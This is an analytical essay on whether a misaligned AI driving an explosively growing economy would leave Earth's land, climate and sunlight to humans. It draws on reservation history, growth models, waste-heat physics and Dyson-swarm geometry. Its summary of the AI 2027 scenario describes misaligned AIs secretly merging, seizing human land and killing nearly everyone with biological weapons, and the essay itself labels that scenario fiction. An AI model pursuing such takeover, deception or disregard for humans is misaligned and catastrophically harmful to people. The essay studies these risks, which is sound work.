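Outsiders have also been able to use reservation land without taking it. Since 1891 the government has let them lease allotments. A 2017 federal farm census of 75 reservations found that Native farmers received 13% of the agricultural revenue and non-Native farmers controlled 86% of the harvested cropland. Some of those non-Native farmers own their fields, but many rent. A rancher who can graze cattle on trust land at a low rent gains little from abolishing the reservation, so a reservation can keep its boundaries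 even when its grazing land becomes much more valuable.

Most of the cost of the restrictions on trust land falls on the people they protect. Owners can't mortgage a plot in trust to buy machinery, and the average plot has 13 claimants who must agree on its use. Dippel and colleagues estimate that full title would raise the value of an acre by $973 to $4,765. So although the restrictions have lasted ninety years, they are weak evidence that a powerful group will keep bearing a large cost for a weaker one.

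### Conscience, deterrence and allies

Scott Alexander gives three reasons on Astral Codex Ten why the United States has not taken the remaining land. Enough Americans came to sympathize with Native Americans, or at least to feel squeamish about finishing them off. Tribes could do enough damage in a last fight that taking their land would not be worth it. Other minorities have an interest in protesting when the government strips any group of its rights, because they would fear being next. He offers these reasons from general knowledge and not as findings, but they are useful because a large rise in the land's value would affect each one differently.

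Deterrence would probably fail first. It protects a tribe's land only while the harm the tribe can do outweighs what the land is worth. Discovering gold makes the land more valuable without making the tribe more dangerous, as the Sioux found in the Black Hills. Alexander expects that humans could likewise do enough harm to make a fight unattractive to AI systems for a while, but he thinks that would end at some point as the AIs pulled ahead in numbers, wealth and technology.

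Conscience is more flexible. It helped to end allotment, and there is no fixed land value above which it must fail. But people with a conscience can often find a reason why taking the land is acceptable, as Bishop Hare did when he supported opening the Sioux reservation. A great rise in the land's value would give more people such reasons. As Alexander says, it is unclear whether a misaligned AI would have anything like a conscience.

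Coalitions depend least on what the land is worth. Allies who defend a tribe to protect their own rights care about whether a taking would set a precedent that threatens them, not about the value of its oil. In American law, takings often haven't set such a precedent. The *Lone Wolf* ruling on tribal treaties, for example, did not threaten a white farmer in Ohio, who had no treaty to lose. A group is safest when the same rule protects its land and everybody else's, because then nobody can break the rule for that group alone. Alexander worries that humans may be so obviously different from AIs that AIs could agree to exclude them without any AI feeling threatened. He also allows that some AIs might value humans a little and argue for giving them legal standing.

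### Nature reserves and a copper mine

Wild animals cannot defend their land through courts or treaties, so nature reserves are a useful second test of whether protected land survives once it becomes valuable. Governments mostly put reserves where they are cheap. In *High and Far* (2009), Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff examined the protected areas of 147 countries and found that most national networks are biased towards high, steep land far from roads and cities. Much of that land would have stayed wild without protection. The bias is strongest in the most strictly protected areas.

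Governments also reverse protections. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner et al., 2019) lists 3,749 legal changes in 73 countries that weakened, shrank or abolished protected areas between 1892 and 2018. These changes removed about 520,000 square kilometres from protection and loosened the rules on another 1.66 million. Industrial-scale extraction and development, such as mining, oil and large dams, accounted for 62% of them. This fits the expectation that protection fails more often where its opportunity cost is high, but the list includes only cases where protection failed, so it can't show how often valuable reserves survive.

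Protected areas covered nearly 19 million square kilometres in 2009, about an eighth of the world's land. Governments have withdrawn protection from the equivalent of less than 3% of that area. This low share is weak evidence that protection holds when somebody wants the land for something else. A reserve on a remote mountainside may last a century because nobody ever did. The same problem applies to tribal land since 1934, because 47 years of allotment had already removed much of the best of it.

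Oak Flat, in Arizona's Tonto National Forest, lies west of the San Carlos Apache Reservation, and many Apache hold it sacred. The federal government closed it to mining in 1955. Prospectors later found one of North America's largest copper deposits deep beneath it, and in 2014 Congress ordered the Forest Service to trade the land to a mining company, Resolution Copper. Datacentres need copper for wiring and power supply, but so do houses, cars and electricity grids, and the plan predates the present AI boom. The San Carlos Apache Tribe opposes the mine, which would eventually turn the site into a crater nearly two miles wide. In May 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge from Apache Stronghold, a group that argued the trade would violate its members' religious freedom. The company must give up about twice as much land as it receives, but that land goes to the federal government,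 not the Apache.

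## How soon an automated economy would need the Earth's land

Farms and railways spread across the American West only as fast as people arrived to build and run them, so settlers took decades to find a use for much of the land they had left to tribes. AI companies have wanted little land so far but already face resistance. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas stopped new datacentres from connecting to the state's main grid until regulators had audited their power and water use. By then, large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). About 90% of the requests came from datacentres.

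Developers will not build all of this, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) reminded landowners that a place in the queue guarantees nothing. If they did build it all, and ran every datacentre on solar power, the panels would cover some 10,700 square kilometres, or 1.5% of Texas. This assumes efficient panels laid edge to edge in a sunny place, which yield about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The Texans who oppose datacentres worry mainly about the grid, the water supply and pollution from gas generators, and hardly at all about running out of land. Land as a whole would become scarce only if the economy's use of power grew several hundredfold.

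### An economy that builds its own workers

A builder who buys a second excavator needs a second driver. Machines have become much cheaper over the past two centuries, but factories can't make drivers, and physical output still takes decades to double. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, would change that. It could also operate robots, so factories could produce workers as well as excavators. Once machines build and run more machines without human labour, physical production could grow very fast, which is called an industrial explosion. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. The robot earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

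Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates the speed of this growth from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. To compile these tables, government statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. For example, the entry for aluminium smelting shows how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to make aluminium. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry holds. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

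The calculation is easiest to follow for an economy with one industry, which makes only machines. It owns $100 of machines, and they produce $100 of new machines a year. Production uses up $40 of that output, and replacing worn-out machines takes another $10. The remaining $50 can go into expanding the stock, which therefore grows at 50% a year and doubles in about 17 months. In today's economy people would consume most of the $50, since extra machines would stand idle without anyone to run them. In symbols, the maximum growth rate is

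g = (1 − a − d) / k

where a is the share of output that production uses up, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the value of the equipment needed to produce one dollar of output a year.

With hundreds of industries, a, d and k become tables, A, D and K, with a row and a column for each industry. If x lists the output of every industry, and all of it goes back into production, then

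x = (A + D + gK)x

The mathematician John von Neumann found a way to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries in such an economy can grow together. His solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain this rate, with far more machinery and metal production than in today's economy. Binder takes the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and replaces human labour with robots and computing. He finds that output could double roughly once a year, or in well under two years allowing for the time needed to build factories. If the economy reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months.

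These figures assume current energy sources, but cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, though burning them on that scale would badly damage the climate, which an indifferent AI might accept. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's production costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

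The growth would also start slowly, because today's economy produces many restaurant meals but few machine tools. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after AGI arrives. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again.

All this depends on full automation, and Binder thinks current AI is not close to it. His attempts to automate his own job have failed. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thinks humanoid robots are nowhere near good enough, and notes that Waymo's self-driving cars work but the company still needs years to build enough of them and get regulators' approval. Binder replies that such lags would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. Even if people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production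 could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

Binder assumes that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then, but this is a guess about technology that input-output tables can't support. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum made a broader version of this criticism. The poster thought Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood".

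### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe the same process in three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. At first AI would direct human workers, perhaps watching and advising them through their phones. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with roughly a factor of two coming from better individual work, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots, and their numbers would double in about a year at first. Eventually machines built on the scale of atoms might double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think sophisticated machines might manage this because fruit flies can double in days under ideal conditions and rats in about six weeks.

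Their one-year figure agrees with Binder's, but this is weak confirmation. They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method they rely on most, which compares what US factories produce with what the factories' equipment is worth. Their other method, which estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction, gives a similar answer after several large adjustments.

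Goods usually get cheaper to make as producers make more of them, and cheaper robots would multiply faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on records of other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each.

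Binder has separately estimated how fast an energy system could reproduce itself with better technology. An ordinary solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. His alternative is a thin plastic film that a machine would roll out over the ground and staple down. The film would last one year, compared with 25 for a normal panel, but that would be enough in an economy that doubles every few weeks, because within a year the film could power the production of many replacements. After accounting for factories, power lines and delays, he estimates that such a system could double in ten days to a month at best.

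The film depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and its batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have run for only hundreds of hours. The estimate also covers only energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips might take longer to multiply because their supply chains are more complicated, so a doubling time of a few weeks is closer to a lower limit than a forecast.

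### Eight doublings to all the land

If the doubling time stays constant, the time to reach any limit is

years to the limit = doubling time × log₂(limit / present use)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between present use and the limit. The world now uses roughly 18 terawatts (TW) of power, including the fuel it burns. Binder puts the output of solar panels on all the Earth's land at about 6,000 TW, which is 333 times as much. Growing by a factor of 333 takes about 8.4 doublings, since eight doublings multiply a quantity by 256 and nine by 512.

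| Doubling time | From 18 TW to panels on all land | From a tenth of the land to all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 17 years | 6.6 years |
| One year | 8.4 years | 3.3 years |
| Three weeks | 25 weeks | 10 weeks |

These times are rough, because growth would probably start slowly and might speed up later. If the first two doublings took six years, as Binder expects for electricity, and each later one took a year, panels would cover all land about 12 years after AGI arrived. If growth began at one doubling a year and sped up after every third doubling, as in the example above, covering the land would take about five years.

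The limit matters less than the doubling time. Binder's 6,000 TW applies the yield of a sunny site to Greenland and Antarctica as well, so the true figure is lower, but halving it removes only one doubling. Covering the oceans too would add fewer than two. (The heat from so much industry may set a lower limit than the supply of land.)

A steadily doubling economy would take most of the land in its last few doublings. Solar panels supplying today's power use would cover 0.3% of the Earth's land. If power use doubled every year, they would cover only about 10% after five years, then the other 90% in the next three and a half. Suppose humans kept an enclave on the tenth of the land that the AI valued least, and the AI built everywhere else first. A year before its panels reached the border, they would cover 45% of the Earth's land. People in the enclave could then reasonably point out that the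 AI had never needed their land and still had plenty of room elsewhere.

An enclave on land with the best sunshine, minerals or transport links would come under pressure earlier, because the AI would presumably start there. People already live in many of these places.

### What might stop the growth first

Materials could run short before land does. Binder's solar film contains caesium and iodine, and 100 TW of it would need about 0.3 million tonnes of caesium and 9 million of iodine. Known reserves, the deposits worth mining at today's prices, are at most 0.19 million tonnes of caesium and 6.3 million of iodine. Both would run out within about two and a half doublings of present power use. By 1,000 TW the system would need twice the world's tin reserves. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and thinks designs without caesium should be possible.

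He expects copper to run short only once panels cover most of the land, but by his own figures it could happen sooner. A system covering all land would need about 5.3 billion tonnes. Known copper resources, including deposits too poor to mine today, come to 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for little more than a quarter of the land. Estimates that include undiscovered deposits reach 5 or 6 billion tonnes, which would be roughly enough, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Scarcity could make the later doublings slower and more expensive. To protect much land, however, it would have to stop growth well before the land ran out, because an economy that covers a quarter of the land is only two doublings away from covering all of it.

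Limited demand might stop growth earlier, at least while the economy serves people. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If power use also grew tenfold, solar panels on 3% of the land could supply it. People would no doubt want more, but an economy that produced only for them might level off with most of the planet unused. But Binder expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting to keep up with one another. A misaligned superintelligence would not need customers, since it could build more factories for its own purposes.

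Governments could also forbid the growth. Binder thinks they would slow it but struggle to stop it, because a ban in one American state would move the factories and their profits to a neighbouring state. The Texas pause is a small test of this on ordinary datacentres. According to National Law Review, it may not have covered sites in the roughly 50 counties outside the main grid, or sites that generate all their own power. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to pause datacentre permits too, but campaigners found it was still clearing some construction permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed normal reviews in November, before the grid operator had published its findings.

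Voters can also obstruct a profitable industry. In Texas, Abbott lost re-election that month to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep datacentre approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. By 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered the state's questions, but only six of more than 400 had indicated they would make their individual answers public, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). An election like this can slow construction only while elected officials control the permits, which they would not do after an AI takeover.

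### The scenario in *AI 2027*

AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes how humans might lose that control. In the version where the AI race continues, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI does the planning and governments waive most of their rules. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. The two countries' AIs then secretly agree to merge into a single misaligned successor, and by early 2030 its robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean.

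The AI next wants land where people live. It gets permission easily because there are trillions of dollars to be made and it already controls the government and the media. For about three months it builds around people, putting solar panels and factories on open grassland and polar ice. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining people are "too much of an impediment" and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. It keeps scans of some of the victims' brains for study or possible revival.

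This is fiction written to make a forecast concrete, so it is not evidence that an AI would behave this way. Its timing is hard to reconcile with its growth rate. In the scenario, the zones' economy doubles in about a year, or somewhat less because they can trade with the human economy. Two years of yearly doublings would raise the world's power use to 72 TW, which panels on little more than 1% of the land could supply. The AI's economy would have to double much faster to need the rest of the land by mid-2030, and AI 2027 suggests that the number of robots might eventually double in weeks or even hours. Otherwise the AI would be killing people for the particular land they occupied, or because they got in its way, while nearly all the Earth's land was still free.

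## How waste heat limits industry on Earth

An economy that ran on nuclear power could leave most of the land empty and still make the planet too hot for people. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. A computer chip turns all its electricity into heat, and even the light from a lamp becomes heat once a wall absorbs it. Keeping factories out of a human enclave wouldn't protect it from this heat, because the whole Earth would warm. Sparing the people inside would also mean limiting what the AI built outside.

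Cities get rid of their heat fairly easily. An estimate from 1878 put London's heat output at about 12 watts per square metre, mostly from coal. Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, point out that this heat, together with people's body heat, would have made the city more than 30°C hotter than the countryside within a day if none of it had escaped. Wind and rising air carried most of it away. The Earth as a whole is surrounded by vacuum, so it can lose heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light.

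### Six doublings to about two degrees

A warm body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which starts from absolute zero and has a unit, the kelvin (K), the same size as a Celsius degree. The Earth's temperature settles where it radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

F = σT⁴

Here F is the sunlight absorbed per square metre, about 238 watts averaged over the globe, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. This gives a T of 255 K, or −18°C. The surface is warmer, about 15°C on average, because the atmosphere traps heat. If industry adds waste heat q per square metre, the temperature has to rise until

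F + q = σ(T + ΔT)⁴

Raising T by 1% raises T⁴ by about 4%, so for small changes

ΔT ≈ (T/4) × (q/F)

If the added heat is 1% of the absorbed sunlight, the Earth warms by 255/4 × 0.01, or about 0.6°C.

That leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 extra watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C. At the same ratio, waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 watts per square metre, would warm it by nearly 2°C. Human energy use now adds 0.04 watts per square metre and the greenhouse gases people have emitted add 2.7, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), so waste heat at the 1% level would add roughly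 as much heat again as those gases do.

The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷ or so. Both totals follow from Balbi and Lingam's figures and from those in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), which takes the 30% from NASA. The rule uses the absorbed total, and using the intercepted total instead would understate the warming by 30%.

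One per cent of the smaller total is 1,200 TW. Power use would reach that level after about six doublings from today's 18 TW, two fewer than it would take to cover all the land with solar panels. Anyone who wanted to keep the climate roughly as it is would have to stop increasing power use somewhere near 1%. That is not a sharp limit on the heat budget, which is the amount of extra heat the Earth can shed while staying cool enough for humans.

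The warming would also lag behind the release of heat. If 1,200 TW went entirely into the top 100 metres of the oceans, that layer would need about four years to warm by 1°C. An economy doubling every year could exceed the budget several times over before people felt most of the warming.

### Where the energy comes from

Burning coal and splitting uranium add heat to the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, and nuclear fusion would do the same. Wind and hydroelectric power use energy that was already moving through the atmosphere and would have become heat anyway. Solar panels also mostly use energy that would have become heat, but they darken the surface, so it absorbs more sunlight.

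Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on pale ground that reflects 30 of them. A black panel there absorbs all 100 and turns 25 into electricity, which becomes heat when somebody uses it. The Earth gains the 30 watts that the ground used to reflect, or 1.2 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. On darker ground that reflects only 10 watts, the panel adds 0.4 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A typical coal or nuclear plant releases about 3, so solar power adds less heat, but not a negligible amount. Balbi and Lingam put the heat from solar power at no more than 30% of the power collected, but they count all the sunlight a panel absorbs as power, and no real panel can turn all of it into electricity.

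On these figures, a solar economy would add 1,200 TW of extra heat once it produced between 1,000 and 3,000 TW of electricity. Its panels would then cover between a sixth and a half of the Earth's land. People living in an enclave on the last tenth of the land to be built on would feel the heat well before the panels reached their border.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman supposes that people harvest much more energy, 5 to 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. He takes this to be close to the most energy use the planet could sustain. It comes to a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if machines became as efficient as biology, each person's share could power 50,000 brains' worth of AI or 10,000 human-sized robots.

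A million watts each for eight billion people is 8,000 TW, nearly seven times the 1% budget. If all of it were new heat, the Earth would warm by about 4°C before feedbacks and perhaps 12°C with them. Solar panels would reduce this warming only if they stood on fairly dark ground. The 1% budget allows about 150,000 watts per person, which is about 60 times what people use today and enough to run 7,500 brains' worth of AI. Shulman's broader argument about how rich such an economy could be still holds at the lower figure, but his own figure is too high for an Earth with anything like its present climate.

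Whoever ran the economy could increase the heat budget. Removing the greenhouse gases that people have added would make room for about 1,400 TW of waste heat. Balbi and Lingam also mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space. A shade that blocked 1% of sunlight would offset added heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, but it would somewhat reduce crop growth and solar power. People would then depend on the AI to maintain the shade for as long as its industry kept running.

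### What researchers say about the limit

In a peer-reviewed paper, Balbi and Lingam estimate how long any industrial civilization could keep growing on an Earth-like planet. They find that if its energy use grew by about 1% a year, waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. They take their temperature thresholds from other research. A rapid warming of about 6°C might collapse biodiversity worldwide, and 12°C could make large areas uninhabitable for humans. At an average temperature of around 57°C, the planet would enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it could lose much of its water.

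The table applies their method to each level, starting from today's average surface temperature. It leaves out feedbacks, so the real Earth would probably reach each level with less heat.

| Warming at the surface | Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power | Doublings from 18 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 1% | 1,200 TW | 6.1 |
| 6°C (biodiversity collapse) | 9% | 10,400 TW | 9.2 |
| 12°C (large areas uninhabitable) | 18% | 21,500 TW | 10.2 |
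| 42°C (moist greenhouse) | 72% | 88,000 TW | 12.3 |
| 85°C (water boils) | 181% | 220,000 TW | 13.6 |

Once waste heat has caused mild warming, only about four more doublings would make much of the Earth's surface too hot for people. Climate feedbacks might reduce that to fewer than three.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy demand grew by 15% a year, the Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years. This is less useful than it sounds, because the calculation applies the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand to all energy use, and AI accounted for only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Boiling is also a strange limit to choose, because at the same growth rate the added heat would pass 1% after about 27 years. The calculation also starts from 255 K, as if the Earth had no greenhouse effect, which makes the time about five years too long.

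A second preprint, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. It argues that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will limit AI in the coming decades more than data or money will. It proposes keeping humanity's total heat output near its present level and making everything else more efficient so that AI can expand. The basic physics is right, but the paper gives no figure for the Earth's limit, its curves are sketches, and none of its five references is a work of climate science. It also describes the Earth's capacity to shed heat as already near its maximum, which is hard to reconcile with the radiation law it cites, since a warmer Earth radiates more.

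Datacentres are a long way from the limit. The International Energy Agency expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 0.11 TW. Their consumption would then have to double 13 times to reach 1,200 TW, which would take about sixty years at 15% growth a year. Heat would therefore matter within a few decades only if growth became much faster, as it would in an industrial explosion.

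### Moving industry into space

Keeping the economy growing and the Earth liveable would eventually require building elsewhere. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity to shed heat. The interview's introduction presents the heat limit as a pressure to move economic activity off the planet, starting with computing, because a chip in orbit can send its results to Earth by radio or laser.

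Companies have begun to plan for this, though mostly for other reasons. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission allowed Elon Musk's company SpaceX to launch up to a million datacentre satellites, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). SpaceX must have 100,000 in orbit by 2035, half a million by 2038 and all of them by 2040. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company and Smith's employer, has applied to launch 51,600, and Google launched a test satellite in October. Datacentres in orbit would get nearly continuous sunlight and avoid the shortage of land, water and grid connections, according to UA.News. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX also cites, in its application, the aim of a civilization that uses the energy of the whole Sun.

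SpaceX's first orbital datacentre design supplies 150 kilowatts, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). A million such datacentres would provide 0.15 TW, which is more than all the world's datacentres are likely to use in 2030 but only about 1/8,000 of the 1% heat budget. Even if everything went to plan, the largest project of this kind would have moved a negligible amount of heat off the Earth by 2040.

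This may not happen as planned. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, has estimated what one megawatt of computing in orbit requires, as Universe Today's *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* reports. It would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels and about 2,500 of radiators, because a satellite also has to radiate all its heat away. The craft would weigh between 34 and 59 tonnes. At that weight per megawatt, a million of SpaceX's satellites would weigh between 5 and 9 million tonnes. Starship, the company's largest rocket, would need at least 50,000 flights, each carrying 100 tonnes, to launch them. That is more than 70 flights a week from 2027 to 2040. SpaceX may well manage a lighter design, but the satellites would also wear out and need replacing.

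Replacing hardware is also a large cost. A gigawatt of computing in orbit, equal to one big datacentre on the ground, would need about 12,000 tonnes of new computing hardware a year, according to Universe Today's *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, which covers another of Turyshev's papers. That is more than two Starship flights a week. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) also makes the timing of orbital datacentres depend on Starship.

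Zhu and Zhu add that launches heat the Earth too, so a satellite has to run for some time before it avoids more heat than its launch released. Each Starship flight burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, so the flights needed to keep a gigawatt running in orbit would release only about a fifth of the heat avoided by moving it there.

These are reasons not to launch industry from Earth, but they have little bearing on building it in space. On Turyshev's figures, keeping 1,200 TW in orbit would take nearly three million Starship flights a week. No plausible improvement in rockets would make that many launches practical, so a move on this scale would have to use metal and silicon mined and processed on the Moon or the asteroids. Universe Today concedes that orbital datacentres would obviously compete with those on Earth if off-world industry eliminated launch costs.

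### Running machines on a hotter Earth

An indifferent AI could let the Earth heat up. Consider an average surface temperature of 57°C, the moist greenhouse level, which is far beyond what people could live with outdoors. The costs to machines can be estimated roughly:

- Server chips commonly run at around 85°C. In air at 15°C they are 70 degrees warmer than their surroundings, but in air at 57°C only 28 degrees, so they would need about two and a half times as much air or water flowing past them.
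- Equipment that had to stay at 25°C would need refrigeration, which would take at least 11% as much energy as the heat it removed and probably several times that minimum.
- Silicon solar panels lose 0.3 to 0.4% of their output for each degree of warming, or about 15% in all.
- A power station's maximum efficiency depends on the gap between its hot and cold sides. With a hot side at 800 K, the ceiling would fall from 64% to 59%.

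There is also a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, called Landauer's limit. It is proportional to absolute temperature, so it would rise by 15%. But as Zhu and Zhu note, real computers give off vastly more heat than this minimum, so the increase would hardly affect them.

These losses might total a few tenths of the AI's output, but it could run 20 to 70 times as much industry on Earth as the 1% budget allows, depending on how strong the feedbacks were. The heat limit would not make such an AI stop at a temperature people could survive. An AI that cared slightly about humans might not stop there either, if it kept a few of them in a shelter like the one Greenblatt imagines.

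Machines would reach their own limit not far beyond this. If the air averaged 100°C, it would be too hot for ordinary chips to run safely, and every datacentre would need refrigeration. So an indifferent AI that kept growing would probably move into space too, but perhaps six doublings later than one that wanted to keep the Earth liveable. People would be safe from the heat only if building in space became cheaper than building on Earth before those doublings began. Turyshev's estimates suggest that building in space is much more expensive now, and an AI could use the Earth's extra industry to build the factories that would eventually make it cheap.

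## What share of its resources an AI would give up

An AI that moved its industry into space would keep most of its heat off the Earth, but its solar collectors could block sunlight from reaching the planet. To leave the Earth to humans, it would have to let that light through. It would probably also have to build more slowly at the start, to avoid ruining the climate before its factories moved. The AI would probably lose more from this delay than from the sunlight it gave up, though the loss from delay is harder to calculate and depends mostly on how patient the AI is.

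### A swarm made from Mercury

The most detailed plan for a Dyson swarm is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a preprint about how easily a civilization could spread to other galaxies. They propose taking Mercury apart and turning half its mass into mirrors that orbit the Sun at Mercury's distance, about 58 million kilometres. The mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres, so half of Mercury would supply 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. This is more than the mirrors need, since they could be films a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts.

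Collectors would supply the energy to lift material for more collectors, so the swarm would grow much like an automated economy on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, where sunlight delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. They assume that a third of it becomes usable energy and that a tenth of that energy is used to launch rock off the planet, at nine megajoules per kilogram. They also allow five years to turn rock into working collectors. In five years, one square kilometre of panels can lift about five million tonnes of rock. Half of that rock is suitable, enough for roughly 670 square kilometres of new collectors.

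Multiplying by 670 six times gives more than the area of the whole sphere, so at five years per round, covering it takes about thirty years. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure is 31 years and 85 days. If each round took six months, the same calculation would give about five years.

Nobody has built machines that can do this, and Armstrong and Sandberg don't predict that anyone will. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. They admit, for example, that it's unclear how to cool Mercury's core while digging it up.

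For most of those thirty years, people on Earth would notice nothing. After five rounds, the collectors would cover about 0.3% of the sphere, and the final round would add nearly all the rest.

### The hole in the swarm

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At the Earth's distance d, its light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and the Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The Earth's share is therefore

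πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky's figure of one part in 2.2 billion, from the essay MIRI published, counts only the share of the Sun's light that lands on the Earth. An AI with collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need to leave a much bigger hole to let that light through.

The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light from every part of its disc has to get past the collectors. Imagine a tapering tube with the Sun filling the wide end and the Earth filling the narrow end. Any collector inside the tube casts some shade on the Earth. At a distance a from the Sun, the tube's radius is

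r = S(1 − a/d) + R(a/d)

where S is the Sun's radius, 696,000 kilometres. Mercury is 0.387 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, which makes r about 429,000 kilometres, slightly more than the distance from here to the Moon. The hole then takes up (r/2a)² of the sphere, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. That is one part in 73,000, about 30,000 times the Earth's own share. (This is a rough calculation from the geometry, not part of Armstrong and Sandberg's design.)

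The hole would also have to move, because the Earth takes a year to go round the Sun while a collector at Mercury's distance takes 88 days. The simplest solution would be to keep collectors out of the strip that the hole passes over in a year, which covers r/a of the sphere, or about 0.7%. Treating the Sun as a point gives far smaller figures, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the hole and 0.004% for the strip, but openings that small would leave the Earth almost dark.

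In practice an AI could give up less than 0.7%. Orbiting collectors could not avoid the strip, since every orbit around the Sun either crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice or lies within it. But a collector that can turn edge-on to the Sun needs to do so only when it would otherwise shade the Earth, for a few hours at a time. The average loss is then 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ again.

Most of that loss is recoverable. By the time light from the hole reaches the Earth's distance, it has spread over a disc about 4.4 million kilometres wide, and the Earth catches one part in 30,000 of it. Collectors farther out could catch the rest, or mirrors could send it back to the swarm. Either would bring the loss close to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Using lenses in the swarm to allow a smaller hole would not work. To deliver the same light, a smaller hole would have to appear brighter from the Earth than the Sun's surface,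 and no lens or mirror can make sunlight appear brighter than its source.

An AI might close the hole in its solar collectors and light the Earth with lamps. If a third of the sunlight it collected became electricity and half the electricity became light, replacing all the Earth's sunlight would take 2.7 billionths of the Sun's output. Lighting only farmland would take much less. People would then depend on the AI for daylight, though even with a hole they would depend on it to keep stray collectors out of the way.

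### Collectors beyond the Earth

A swarm that completely enclosed the Sun at Mercury's distance would darken the Earth but might not freeze it. The energy the swarm collected would end up as heat, which it would have to radiate away as infrared at around 600 K. The Earth might still receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared, which plants cannot use to grow.

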